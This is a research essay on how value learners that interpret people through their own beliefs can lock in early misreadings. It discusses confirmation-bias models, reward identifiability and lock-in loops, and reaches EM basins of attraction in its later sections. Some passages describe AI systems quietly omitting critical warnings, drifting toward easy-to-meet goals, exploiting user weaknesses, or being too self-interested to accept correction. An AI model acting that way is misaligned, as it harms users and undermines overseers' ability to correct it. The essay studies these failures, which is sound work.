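# Value learners that interpret people through their own beliefs: how early misreadings persist and how to correct them

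## What a bootstrapped value learner is

A *value learner* is a system that infers what people want from evidence about them and acts on that estimate, so that nobody has to write it all down. The evidence can be nearly anything a person does, including the answers they pick, the corrections they make and their passing remarks. Some value learners are much more ambitious than others. Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* describes a machine that learns one explicit utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) good enough for the machine to serve people's interests better than they would themselves. A more modest example is a chat assistant that tries to pick up whether a user likes long answers.

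In the modest case, the assistant has to learn whether one user wants brief or detailed answers. She never fills in a form stating her preference, but after a long answer she writes "thanks, that's enough". She may have meant "stop there", in which case she wants brief answers, or "that covered it", in which case the long answer suited her. A *misreading* is a wrong inference about what she wants or what she meant.

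A *bootstrapped* value learner uses its current beliefs about a person's values, meaning the probabilities it has stored, to interpret, label or select the next piece of evidence. It then updates those beliefs on the result, so an early misreading can come to look confirmed.

Real users are about this hard to read. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, point out that people seldom state how they want an assistant to behave, and mostly show it through reactions scattered over unrelated sessions. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, marked which user turns in 109 chat conversations contained feedback on the previous answer. Two of them independently labelled about half of the conversations, and their agreement on the kind of feedback was a Cohen's kappa of 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, gave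 the same detailed label as the humans on 49% of turns. A current model would probably do better, but even the two human labellers disagreed about some remarks. One user wrote "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step", which is both praise and complaint.

### The choice model

To learn anything from a click or a remark, the learner needs some model of how wants produce behaviour. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, sets out the standard one. It treats a piece of behaviour as a choice from a set of options, and makes better options exponentially more likely:

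P(choosing c) = exp(β × value of c) / sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

Here β is the *reliability parameter*, the learner's estimate of how closely a person's choices follow that person's preferences. At β = 0, the person picks at random. As β grows, the person almost always picks the best option, and a negative β describes someone who tends to pick the worst. Milli shows that if the learner knows only that the person falls short of the best available value by some average amount, the distribution that assumes nothing further (the one with maximum entropy) has exactly this exponential form, and β decreases as the shortfall increases.

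Suppose the assistant shows the user a short and a long version of an answer, and she picks the short one. If she wants brief answers, the short version is worth 1 to her and the long one 0; if she wants detail, the values are reversed. With β = 1, the probability that she picks the short version is e/(e + 1), or about 0.73, if she wants brief answers, and 0.27 if she wants detail. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of these probabilities, which is e, or about 2.72. If the assistant started out 60% confident that she wants brief answers, the odds rise from 1.5 to 4.08, which is a probability of 0.80. With β = 3, the same choice would raise the probability to 0.97, and with β = 0 it would stay at 0.60.

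That was an easy case, because the assistant knew what the options were. Milli's framework also treats remarks as choices from the set of things the person might have said instead, but nobody observes that set. Milli warns that a learner that gets the set wrong may infer the wrong values. For example, the same equation applied to the same remark, "Thanks, that's enough", gives evidence for brief answers if the alternative in her mind was "go on", but for the long answer she just got if the alternative was "that doesn't answer my question".

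### The loop

Suppose that users who want brief answers and users who want detail say "thanks, that's enough" equally often. Then the remark carries no information about which kind of user this is, the ratio in Bayes' rule is 1, and a learner that does the sum properly stays at 0.60. A crude bootstrapped learner does something else:

1. **Interpret.** At 60% for "brief", the likelier meaning is "stop there", so the learner records the remark as a vote for short answers.
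2. **Update.** It treats the vote as if she had clicked on the short version. The estimate goes from 0.60 to 0.80.
3. **Interpret again.** She says the same thing the next day. At 0.80 the "stop there" reading looks better still, and the learner records another vote.

The second remark raises the estimate to 0.92 and the third to 0.97, though none of the remarks contained any information. If the assistant had started at 0.40, the same three remarks would have lowered its estimate to 0.20, then 0.08, then 0.03.

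Using a prior belief to guess what someone meant is reasonable. People do it constantly, and Bayes' rule requires it. The problem arises between steps 1 and 2, when the learner treats a guess based on its estimate as independent evidence for that estimate.

The recorded vote is a *pseudo-label*, a label the learner makes and then trains on as if it were true. *Self-training* is repeated training on one's own pseudo-labels. It is closely related to *expectation-maximization* (EM), a standard statistical algorithm for data with a hidden part, which here is what the user meant. Given her whole chat log, EM would use its current estimate of her preference to assign probabilities to the possible meanings of every remark, re-estimate her preference from those probabilities, and repeat both steps on the same log until the estimate stopped changing.

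Where the estimate stops changing, the learner has reached a *fixed point*, a set of beliefs that its own update leaves unchanged. The crude assistant has one at certainty that she wants brief answers and another at certainty that she wants detail. The *starting point* is whatever the learner believes before the loop begins, whether that comes from a prior, from some seed labels or from a pretrained model. All the starting points from which the loop ends at the same fixed point form that fixed point's *basin of attraction*. If she only ever says "thanks, that's enough", everything above 0.5 lies in the basin of "brief" and everything below it in the basin of "detailed". (At exactly 0.5 the outcome depends on how the program breaks ties.)

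*Entrenchment* occurs when a misreading persists even though the learner keeps receiving evidence that would correct it if read neutrally. For example, a user who wants detail keeps asking follow-up questions, and the assistant keeps treating them as new topics. *Drift* occurs when the learned standard moves away from what people want over successive rounds, as when an assistant trims recipes in March and safety warnings in June.

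### Why anyone builds one

The obvious way to correct the learner is to ask people for *anchor labels*, which are human judgments whose content does not depend on the learner's current estimate. These labels are scarce. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the usual reasons in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*: human preference data is expensive and hard to collect at scale, and human raters may not be able to judge systems that outperform them. With a single user, labels are even scarcer, because there is only one person to ask and, as Liu and colleagues note, asking for feedback can disrupt the conversation.

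Alternatively, the designers could fix a rule for interpreting people and never update it, but the rule will be wrong somewhere. In the discussion under the post on ambitious value learning, Shah argues that any method of inferring values from behaviour needs a model of the mistakes people make. One commenter proposed trusting what people say about how they want their lives to go. Shah thought this was better than most such models but still open to *misspecification*, where no hypothesis the learner can represent is true. Our brief-or-detailed assistant is probably misspecified already, because a user who wants brief answers during work hours and detailed ones in the evening fits neither of its two hypotheses. Li and colleagues simulated four users based on television characters, each with 14 preferences about how an assistant should behave, and 18 of the 56 preferences differed between work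 and private life.

A learner that revises how it interprets people is attractive, and several kinds are already in use or under study. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that its Claude models use a written constitution to help rank possible responses, and that these rankings can train future versions. Fu and colleagues analyse self-rewarding models, in which a model's own probability for an answer serves as the reward in its next round of training. Other methods search for the set of labels that is most coherent according to the model, then train on that set. Assistants with a memory store notes about the user and use them to answer later questions. Cahyono (2026) tested this behaviour in *Remembered as Brief*.

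Cahyono's experiments closely resemble the brief-or-detailed case. In one control condition, users asked only for a two-line summary of a news article. GLM-5.3 Flash wrote a note that the user likes brevity in 45% of those episodes, treating a request about one article as a general preference. In another condition, the memory held the line "prefers short, simple answers", and the assistants faced 100 everyday decisions on topics such as health, money and safety. The share of answers that left out a critical item rose from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4% to 12% for GPT-6 Luna. Depending on the model, 78% to 96% of the answers with such an omission gave no hint of it. This matters for the loop because a user who doesn't know that a warning is missing won't complain, and an assistant could take her silence for approval, though Cahyono did not test whether assistants do this.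 Li and colleagues found a similar problem over 99 simulated sessions. An assistant that kept its notes in files chose the right behaviour more often than one with no memory, but it also applied preferences outside the context they belonged to.

AI feedback can miss corrections that only the user could have supplied. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had models revise faulty answers with and without the user's complaint. In real conversations, the larger model fixed 89% of the problems with the complaint and 70% without it, while the smaller model fixed 53% and 26%. An AI judge then compared the two revisions in cases where only the one written with the complaint had fixed the problem. It preferred the fixed answer 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. These figures are shaky because the automatic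 check for whether a problem was fixed agreed only weakly with human annotators on real conversations (a kappa of 0.24). On answers that the researchers had damaged on purpose, where the check agreed well with people, the judge did better but still often missed the fix, preferring the fixed answer 55% of the time for the larger model and 81% for the smaller.

### Judging a standard without another standard

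An older puzzle lies behind the engineering problem, and *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) presents it roughly as follows. To learn is to adjust something in response to feedback, and feedback measures how far things are from how they should be. To learn a final value, one it holds for its own sake and not as a means, a system would have to measure that value against some further standard. But then that standard was the final value all along, and the system learned only a means to it. Petersen traces arguments of this kind back to Aristotle and Hume. The assistant faces a small version of the problem. To choose between "short is good" and "thorough is good", it would naturally check what the user wants, but it can find that out only by interpreting her remarks through one of those two beliefs.

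The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose proposal Petersen discusses, keeps the final goal fixed and makes the learner uncertain about its content. For example, a machine's goal might be to realise the values described in a sealed envelope. It spreads its confidence over many candidate utility functions, 3% on one and 17% on another, and acts on the weighted average. As evidence comes in, the machine updates its beliefs about the goal, but the goal stays the same. Petersen accepts this as learning in a sense worth having, but objects that it moves much of the problem to the "value criterion" that scores the candidates, which somebody still has to specify. If beliefs about the world can shape the goal, the system also has an incentive to settle on a goal that is easy to meet, because it then does better by its own standard. Petersen calls this "thinkful wishing", the habit of deciding that things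 out of reach were never worth wanting. An assistant would make its own job easier, for instance, by concluding that its user likes short answers.

Petersen's answer to the circularity is coherence. The system can revise any belief or goal, and it adjusts them together until they conflict as little as possible. Someone who sees a tiny flying elephant decides in the same way whether to doubt their eyes or their ideas about elephants. Petersen adds that coherence has to work on goals the system already has. The crude assistant shows how much depends on those existing goals, because "she wants brief answers and keeps telling me so" and "she wants detailed answers and keeps telling me so" are both coherent. Coherence eliminates the muddled states between these two fixed points but doesn't rule out either one.

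Charlie Steiner ran into the same difficulty with a different approach, described in *How to get value learning and reference wrong* (2019). Steiner had hoped to treat learning as a game in which a human player points at a concept and the machine has to find it. But someone must first tell the machine which part of the world is the human player, and that already requires pointing.

In the later series *Reducing Goodhart*, Steiner stops asking for an independent standard. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what people wanted once something optimises for it.) A person is a physical system, and several models of what she wants can fit it acceptably. Steiner holds that there are no "True Values" that determine which model is right. People do, however, have preferences about how others model them. The user may want her considered requests to outweigh what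 she types at midnight, or may object to an assistant that assumes her preferences at work also apply at home. The learner should learn these preferences too, and they should inform how it interprets everything it learns about her, including these preferences themselves. *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last post of the series, concedes that this is self-referential and calls it acceptable.

That seems right but incomplete. People face the same circularity when they get to know each other, and they manage. But the assistant has to interpret her wishes about being interpreted the same way it interprets everything else, and it can misread "don't take my thanks as a complaint" like any other remark. One of the unsolved problems Steiner lists is how simple a learner's initial state can be while still letting it discover that humans are what it should be learning about. The circularity is harmless only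 if the learner starts close enough to the user that it recognizes her objections as objections.

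## How contrary evidence comes to confirm a misreading

The crude assistant became confident in a belief because of remarks that carried no information. A learner can also grow more confident in a misreading while most of the evidence points the other way. Suppose the user wants detailed answers, but the assistant has come to think she wants brief ones, and most of what she does from now on reflects her real preference.

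An ordinary Bayesian learner recovers quickly from a mistaken prior. Suppose each signal favours her real preference, detailed answers, with probability 0.7, and the assistant begins 90% confident in "brief" (odds of 9 to 1). A signal for brief answers multiplies those odds by 7/3, and a signal for detailed ones divides them by 7/3. Ten typical signals, seven for detail and three for brief, reduce the assistant's confidence in "brief" to 23%. Ten more reduce it to 1%. *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation* (Fryer, Harms and Jackson, 2017) cites a 1949 theorem of Doob's, by which a Bayesian who conditions on the full record of signals in a set-up like this one ends up certain of the truth, with probability 1.

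That guarantee holds only if the learner weighs each signal as it arrived and counts it once. One of its hypotheses has to be true, and the hypotheses have to predict different behaviour, or no amount of data will separate them. The learner also has to account for how its evidence came about, including which questions it asked, what it threw away, and whether its own output had already changed the answers. A bootstrapped learner can break any of these conditions. Which one it breaks determines whether the builder should look for the fault in the code that reads remarks, the model of human error, or the way the system collects data.

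### Ambiguous evidence read as agreement

*First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) models confirmation bias in people, and its model fits a bootstrapped learner with hardly any changes. The learner considers two hypotheses, and each signal favours the true one with probability t, which is greater than 1/2. When a signal contradicts the hypothesis the learner currently thinks more likely, the learner misreads it as agreement with probability q. It reads agreeing signals correctly. It then applies Bayes' rule to the signals as it read them, without allowing for its own misreading.

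While the learner is wrong, a signal moves it towards the truth only if the signal favours the truth (probability t) and the learner reads it correctly (probability 1 − q). So a share t(1 − q) of signals weakens the misreading, and the rest strengthen it. When t(1 − q) is below 1/2, the wrong belief tends to grow, even though most signals contradict it. With t = 0.7, this happens when the learner misreads more than 2/7 (about 29%) of contrary signals. With t = 0.9, the threshold is about 44%.

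Take t = 0.7 and q = 0.35. While the learner is wrong, 45.5% of signals move it towards the truth and 54.5% away. While it is right, its bias helps, and the figures are 80.5% and 19.5%. The learner's confidence depends only on how many more readings it has recorded for one hypothesis than for the other, so its belief is a random walk. For a walk like this, the chance of ever making up one step of a wrong lead is 0.455/0.545, or 0.835. The chance that a learner one step ahead on the right side ever falls back to level is 0.195/0.805, or 0.242. If E is the probability of permanent error from a neutral start, then

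E = 0.3 × (0.165 + 0.835E) + 0.7 × 0.242E

because the first signal is wrong 30% of the time, and after that the learner either never gets back to level (0.165) or gets back and starts again. This gives E = 0.085. The same method works from other starting points:

| Wrong readings ahead | Learner's confidence in the misreading | Probability of permanent error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 9% |
| 1 | 70% | 24% |
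| 3 | 93% | 47% |

For a Bayesian learner with the same signals, the probability is zero in every row. The model keeps q fixed, but a real assistant may well misread more as its notes become more one-sided, which would make a wrong belief harder to abandon the longer it lasts.

Rabin and Schrag also prove that such a learner is overconfident, and that the hypothesis it favours can even be more likely wrong than right. For example, an assistant that starts at 50% and records three signals for brief answers, then two for detailed ones, will be 70% confident in "brief" because it counts one more signal on that side. But it must have read the two signals for detail correctly, since it expected the opposite, whereas it may have misread the second and third signals for "brief". Someone who knew that q was 0.35 would put "brief" at 48%.

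Fryer and colleagues offer one explanation of how the misreading arises. In their model, some signals are clear and others are ambiguous. The learner uses its current belief to decide what each ambiguous signal probably meant, then stores only that interpretation. A learner that already leaned towards detail would remember "detail, unclear, unclear, brief" as "detail, detail, detail, brief". If m is the share of signals that are ambiguous, a wrong belief tends to grow once t(1 − m) is below 1/2, which is the earlier threshold with m in place of q. This requires no fault in the learner other than forgetting which interpretations were guesses.

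In one of their examples, clear signals are right two times in three and half of the signals are ambiguous. Of twelve periods, three bring clear signals for the truth, two bring clear signals against it, five bring ambiguous signals, and two are blank. From this same evidence, a learner that initially gives the truth a 75% probability ends at 99.5%, while one that starts at 25% ends at 2%. Bayesians who ignored the ambiguous signals would have ended at 86% and 40%, and would have converged with more data. The order of the signals also matters, because a learner that began slightly on the right side can end up on the wrong one if the clear signals against the truth come first and lead it to read all the ambiguous ones the same way.

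The assistant has to act on "thanks, that's enough" today, and Fryer and colleagues prove that always taking the likelier reading is close to optimal for an agent that cares mainly about its next few decisions. Keeping the raw remark to reread later helps the assistant learn. A learner that can't keep it can still find the truth if it sometimes deliberately reads against its own belief. In the example above, it has to follow its belief less than two-thirds of the time. A patient learner can do nearly as well as one that already knew the answer if it reads ambiguous signals at random for a trial period and then follows its belief.

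A learner that estimates a quantity, such as the ideal length of an answer, faces a variant of this problem with no safe region. It pulls each signal part of the way towards its current estimate, then averages in the altered signal. If the prior is as uncertain as a single signal, a Bayesian gives the prior a weight of 1% after 99 signals. The double-updating learner still gives it just over 50%, and that weight never falls below half. The first signal gets about a third of the remaining weight.

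Fryer and colleagues tested whether people behave like this by having 608 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk read short summaries of real research on climate change and the death penalty. On each topic, earlier readers had rated two summaries as clearly for a claim, two as clearly against it and two as in between. Ratings of the summaries differed by 0.8 standard deviations between participants at opposite extremes of prior belief, and more than half of the participants moved further from the average view on at least one topic. These results fit the model but don't establish it. The researchers say no experiment of this kind can rule out Bayesian updating, because the participants may have had richer background beliefs that justified their readings.

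Judging evidence by what one already believes is mostly a good idea. Slate Star Codex's *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (2020) gives the example of a friend in Berkeley who reports a coyote outside her house, which is easy to believe, and then a polar bear, which is not. Doubting the bear is ordinary reasoning, but the report should still make a bear slightly more probable than before, or at worst leave the probability unchanged. A learner of the kind that Rabin and Schrag describe would interpret the report as another coyote and become more confident that there are no bears. Discounting contrary evidence is therefore not a fault in itself, but becoming more confident because of it is, and a builder can test for that directly.

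### Contrary choices put down to human error

Clear evidence isn't safe either, because the learner can read a choice correctly and still blame it on the person. Suppose that the user chooses between a short and a long answer ten times, and takes the long one six times. The learner compares two explanations:

- She wants brief answers and chooses at random. The probability of her exact sequence of choices is 0.5^10, or 0.00098.
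- She wants detailed answers and chooses correctly 80% of the time. The probability is 0.8^6 × 0.2^4, or 0.00042.

The explanation with the wrong preference fits 2.3 times better, although she chose detail more often than not. More data widens the gap, and if she keeps choosing the long answer 60% of the time, the wrong explanation will fit about 4,700 times better after a hundred choices. The learner's calculation is correct, but both of its hypotheses are false, and the one that is wrong about her wishes matches her behaviour more closely.

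The comparison was unfair because it tied each preference to a different reliability. If each preference can go with either reliability and all four combinations start out equally likely, the odds favor "detailed" by 1.4 to 1. Allowing intermediate reliabilities favors it more. The observed choices have a probability of 0.00119 if the person wants detail and chooses correctly 60% of the time, which is higher than under either of the original explanations. If the learner starts by treating every reliability from 50% to 100% as equally likely, and averages over them for each preference, the odds for "detailed" rise to 2.6 to 1, a probability of 73%. After a hundred choices in the same proportion, they would be roughly 40 to 1.

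This is joint inference of values and reliability, and it works here because the learner considers the whole range of reliabilities. A bootstrapped learner may instead settle on one estimate at a time. If it starts by assuming that she prefers "brief", it finds that she went against that preference in six choices out of ten. If it doesn't allow reliabilities below chance, its best estimate is β = 0, meaning that she chooses at random. The learner has then reached a fixed point, because with β = 0 nothing she picks can change its estimate of her preference. If it starts from "detailed", the same ten choices give a reliability of 60% and strengthen the correct belief.

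Cederborg and Oudeyer (2014), in *A social learning formalism for learners*, describe designs that deliberately use one estimate to determine another. In one, a robot first learns a simple task from demonstrations and spoken comments, then uses that task to work out what a person means by pressing a "good" or "bad" button. A press might compare the robot's last action with the best possible one or with its previous few attempts. Since the robot knows the correct action, what it did and which button the person pressed, it can test these interpretations against each other. The method depends on the robot already having a few reliable task models, as Cederborg and Oudeyer assume. A robot with the wrong idea of the task would judge an accurate teacher to be erratic, and would use that judgment in the next task.

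### Why more behaviour doesn't settle it

If the learner does allow reliabilities below chance, "wants brief, chooses correctly 40% of the time" fits the ten choices exactly as well as "wants detail, chooses correctly 60% of the time", and both will fit the next thousand equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They split a person into a *reward function*, which scores actions by how much the person values them, and a *planner*, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. They assume the learner already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

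The natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward function together, and they find three absurd explanations among the simplest:

- The person values nothing, and the planner produces this behaviour regardless.
- The person values doing exactly what they do, and the planner always picks the most valued action.
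- The person disvalues exactly what they do, and the planner always picks the least valued action.

A program for any pair of planner and reward function that fits the person's behaviour can also compute that behaviour, and a few more lines are enough to turn the behaviour into any of these three explanations. So none of the three can be much longer than the shortest explanation. Every sensible explanation also has a mirror image of about the same length, in which the signs of both the values and the planner are reversed.

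Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that a sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones is less rigorous, and they call it a conjecture. A sensible explanation of a person has to specify, for instance, how strongly an irrelevant number sways what they will pay for chocolate, and why it sways them less for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, across cultures and sometimes from one day to the next. But even if the conjecture is false, a learner that relies on simplicity can't tell a person's values from their exact opposite.

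Yet people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation, which they call *normative assumptions* because they are partly about what counts as rational. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. For the brief-or-detailed assistant, it would be enough to assume that when the user has read both answers, she picks the one she prefers more often than not. This assumption settles the six-to-four record in favour of detail, but no quantity of chat logs could establish the assumption itself.

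A learner can also go wrong by mistaking weaknesses for preferences. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a recommender that picked one video a day out of 1,000 and tried to get the user to watch to the end. Half of each video's features appealed to the user's preferences and half exploited weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. Users finished about 77% of the videos chosen by a system that knew both their preferences and their weaknesses, against 46% for a system that chose what they would most enjoy. But the first system left users worse off than if they had done something else (about −2.4 on the simulation's scale), while the second left them better off (about +3). A recommender that started with no knowledge of the user behaved more like the first system as it learned. The sizes of these effects depend on how the simulation weighs its features, but a value learner that took finished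 videos as proof of enjoyment would still mistake weaknesses for preferences.

No learner will ever have a perfect model of human error, so it matters whether a slightly wrong one is good enough. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives one pessimistic result and one optimistic one. It measures the error in the human model by KL divergence, a standard way to quantify how far one probability distribution is from another.

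The pessimistic result covers people who choose from a continuous range of actions. For any data set and any tolerance, however small, Hong and colleagues can construct a person who stays within that tolerance of the learner's model in every situation and whose most likely actions are exactly those in the data. The learner still gets this person's values badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the precise actions the learner happened to record, and a real person is unlikely to behave that way.

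The optimistic result requires behaviour to respond smoothly to values. Roughly, if raising the value of chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make vanilla popular again. (The technical condition is strong log-concavity, with a constant c for how strongly it holds.) Then

expected squared error in the inferred values ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the person and the model

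so the bound falls in proportion as the model improves. Hong and colleagues checked the relationship in small grid worlds, where simulated people overestimated their control or cared too little about the future, and in the game Lunar Lander. They also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash too early. As the assumed model moved from a near-perfect player towards one that imitated these people, the error in the inferred landing site shrank, with no sudden failures along the way.

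They warn that the smoothness condition can fail even in a simple navigation problem, and that someone who relied on the bound there could get disastrous results without noticing. They also assume that the correct human model would pick out a single set of values, so their result is compatible with the impossibility proof. Behaviour alone can't supply the human model, but a roughly correct one from another source helps a lot. The ten choices are consistent with this. If the learner assumes a reliability of 80% for both preferences when it is really 60%, it favours "detailed" by 16 to 1 instead of the correct 2.25 to 1, which is overconfident but still the right answer. It went wrong only when it could excuse her choices under one preference and not under the other.

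### Evidence the learner has shaped

A Bayesian learner can safely choose its own questions as long as it takes into account what it asked. An assistant that is 95% sure a user wants brief answers, and sends a long one only one time in twenty, will learn slowly because it rarely gives her anything to compare. The misreading starts to look confirmed when the assistant counts every short answer she accepts without comment as evidence that she prefers brevity, even though she had no long answer to choose instead. In Cahyono's tests, most answers that left out a critical item gave no hint of the omission, which suggests that a user could easily stay silent because she didn't know anything was missing.

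A learner can also reinforce a misreading by discarding labels, for example in a data-cleaning step that drops those the current model rates as implausible. Suppose t = 0.7, so 70% of the incoming labels favour detail, but the model's current estimate is wrongly "brief". If the filter drops a share d of the labels for detail, they become a minority when 0.7(1 − d) < 0.3, or when d exceeds 4/7 (57%). The threshold for misreading was 2/7. It is half as high for every t because a misread label is added to the other side as well as removed from its own. Filtering is therefore the milder fault, but it is easier to overlook because every label that remains is a genuine human judgment.

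People also change what they tell a learner as they watch it learn. Cederborg (2017), in *Artificial learners adopting normative conventions from human teachers*, describes an experiment in which an agent moved to a bad location and then took a series of good steps back to where it had started. Human teachers, who gave feedback by pressing buttons, tended to give more positive than negative feedback over the round trip. An agent that measures what people want by summing their button presses would learn to make messes and clean them up. If the teachers stop pressing once it has learned the task, it can also get a higher total by learning slowly. Cederborg points to a better interpretation, that people press a button to comment on the action the agent just chose. Algorithms built on this interpretation have worked well with human teachers, though none of the interpretations tested in the round-trip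 experiment accounted for everything people did with the buttons.

A learner with many users can change the opinions it is trying to learn. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models one AI advisor and N − 1 people who all try to estimate the same unknown number. Each person repeatedly takes noisy measurements, tells the AI their current belief, and receives the AI's combined belief. The AI gives each person's belief a trust weight λ1, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight λ2, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. People mistakenly treat the AI's belief as independent evidence, when it already contains theirs. Each time old opinions pass from people to the AI and back, their weight is multiplied by (N − 1)λ1λ2.

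If that product is above 1, old opinions come to outweigh new measurements, and the group becomes certain of a false value with probability 1. If it is 1 or less, the group finds the truth. With 100 people, trust weights just above 0.1 are enough, although Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each member less as a group grows. With a single user, λ1λ2 must exceed 1, so either she or the assistant must trust the other's belief more than their own. The theorem gives no figure for how wrong the final belief will be, and a lucky run of early measurements could leave it close to the truth.

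Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop in ordinary language. A hundred agents running on GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model, held opinions on one of four questions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. In each round they consulted an "authority", which was the same model summarising their own opinions, and revised their views. On all four questions the group converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9 out of 1. However, the instructions specified how far the agents should trust the authority, and the agents received no new evidence about the questions, which is the main thing that could have corrected them.

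Their real-world data came from WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT. They measured the diversity of the moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages and checked whether its trend changed suddenly when a new model version replaced an old one, reasoning that most other influences change gradually. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes in the data. Over the whole period, though, diversity fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. When they followed the most active users individually, they estimated a loss of diversity after new releases in all six versions of the analysis, but the result was statistically significant in only two.

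Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. The drops also don't establish that the models misread anyone, because people who write about fewer topics haven't necessarily changed what they want, and nobody checked whether the newer models had misjudged them. The mathematical argument for double counting is much stronger than the evidence that it has already happened to ChatGPT's users.

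Collecting more labels won't necessarily correct this kind of error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider paid raters whose judgments shift under stressful working conditions. Shifts that are independent and centred on the raters' settled preferences average out over many labels, but if the conditions push judgments the same way for months, averaging doesn't remove the shift and the trained model learns it. They have proposed an audit but not yet carried it out, so it isn't known whether stress has this effect on raters. The same would be true of raters who had grown used to an assistant's short answers, since hiring ten times as many of them would only give a more precise measurement of their shifted preference.

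## What results on EM say about the starting point

The brief-or-detailed assistant ends up at one fixed point or the other depending on where it starts, so its designers would like to know how good the start has to be. Some alignment researchers are optimistic that a value learner need only start "close enough" to what people want, because a learner that is roughly right will detect that its estimate needs improving and improve it. On this view, what people want is a fixed point with a large basin of attraction. Most of the argument has been informal, but statisticians have proved theorems on the same question for expectation-maximization (EM), and in simple cases they have worked out how large the basin is.

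### Arguments about the size of the basin

One version of the claim starts from a guessing game. A sender has one of several objects in mind and can send one of a few messages, and a receiver has to guess the object. The receiver first takes the message literally. It then reasons that the sender picked the message most likely to produce the right guess, revises its reading, and repeats this until nothing changes. The final reading satisfies

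P(meaning given message) ∝ P₀(meaning given message) × [1 if this message is the sender's best choice for that meaning, 0 if not]

where P₀ is the literal reading, and the best choice is the message that makes P(meaning given message) highest.

Suppose our user can write either "thanks, that's enough" or "okay, thanks". A literal reading gives "brief" a probability of 60% after the first message and 50% after the second. A user who wants brief answers should then write "that's enough", because the assistant is more likely to understand it correctly (60% against 50%). A user who wants detail should write "okay, thanks" (50% against 40%). Once the assistant works this out, it reads both messages with certainty, and further rounds change nothing. But if the literal reading of "that's enough" had given "brief" 40%, the same reasoning would have produced the opposite code, also with certainty.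 Both codes satisfy the equation, and either works perfectly if the user and the assistant share it. The initial literal reading alone determines which one the assistant adopts.

The proposal is promising because a system could treat everything its designers gave it, including its source code and its model of people, as a message and ask what they meant by it. It could then repair small errors in any of these. But according to the proposal, people don't think through many rounds of such reasoning, so the system would need a reasonable model of how they really choose their words. The tradeoff is that a system that may reinterpret everything has no fixed assumptions to fall back on when it starts outside the basin.

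Another argument is that a capable system would know that fallible people built it to serve their purposes and probably got its goals slightly wrong. It couldn't use its current goals to judge whether to change them, because any change would look bad by those goals, even an improvement. So it should treat what its designers want as a research question, and each advance would make it better at that research. One objection is that a system could understand all this and not care, because serving the purpose people built it for need not be one of its own goals. The argument's proponent accepts that a system with too much self-interest would start outside the basin, and that a language model could easily pick up that much from human writing.

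Wei Dai raises a different doubt in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, a response to Paul Christiano's argument for building *corrigible* systems, which help their overseers correct them. Christiano argued that even a system's rough model of its overseer's preferences would include the overseer's wish for a better model. Dai points out that the overseer's own preferences may be distorted. An overseer may give too much weight to a contemporary ideology, for example, or not want to hear arguments against their moral beliefs, and a helpful machine would preserve both faults. Christiano's conclusion therefore needs a second basin, around the overseer's true values, that is wide enough to include the distorted ones. But if that basin exists, it would also make ambitious value learning more tolerant of errors, and corrigible systems would lose much of their claimed advantage.

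One person who replied to Dai guesses that the basin is "very thin along some dimensions, but very thick along some other dimensions". People are less likely to be wrong about broad principles of reasoning than about particular moral questions, and good principles might remove mistakes faster than they add them. According to another reply, the machine would help shape the society whose members later correct it, and it would be astonishing if such a process had only one stable outcome over several generations.

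These considerations are reasonable, but they don't specify what distance from the target is close enough to start. The EM theorems specify this distance for much simpler learners.

### What EM does in each round

Suppose that the assistant serves many users and has one number for each, the average length of the answers she liked. It assumes that users fall into a few groups. Each group has a typical length, called its centre, and its members are spread around the centre in a bell curve (a *Gaussian*). The assistant doesn't know who belongs to which group. EM begins with a guess at the centres and then repeats two steps:

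1. **E-step.** For each user, compute the probability that she belongs to each group, given the current centres.
2. **M-step.** Move each centre to the average of all the users, weighted by those probabilities.

For example, if two equally large groups have current centres at 100 and 300 words and a standard deviation of 100, a user at 150 words belongs to the first group with probability 0.73. She therefore counts 73% towards the first centre and 27% towards the second.

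Unlike the crude assistant, EM never counts its earlier readings as new evidence. If the data carry no information about the groups, the E-step returns the current estimate and the M-step leaves it unchanged.

EM also has a guarantee that makes it attractive. The *likelihood* of a set of centres is the probability (strictly, the probability density) that they give to the observed data, and no round of EM can lower it. Wu and Zhou (2019), in *Randomly initialized EM algorithm for two-component Gaussian mixture achieves near optimality*, give a short proof. For any candidate centres, define

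B(candidate) = log-likelihood of the candidate − KL divergence between the current interpretation of the data and the candidate's interpretation

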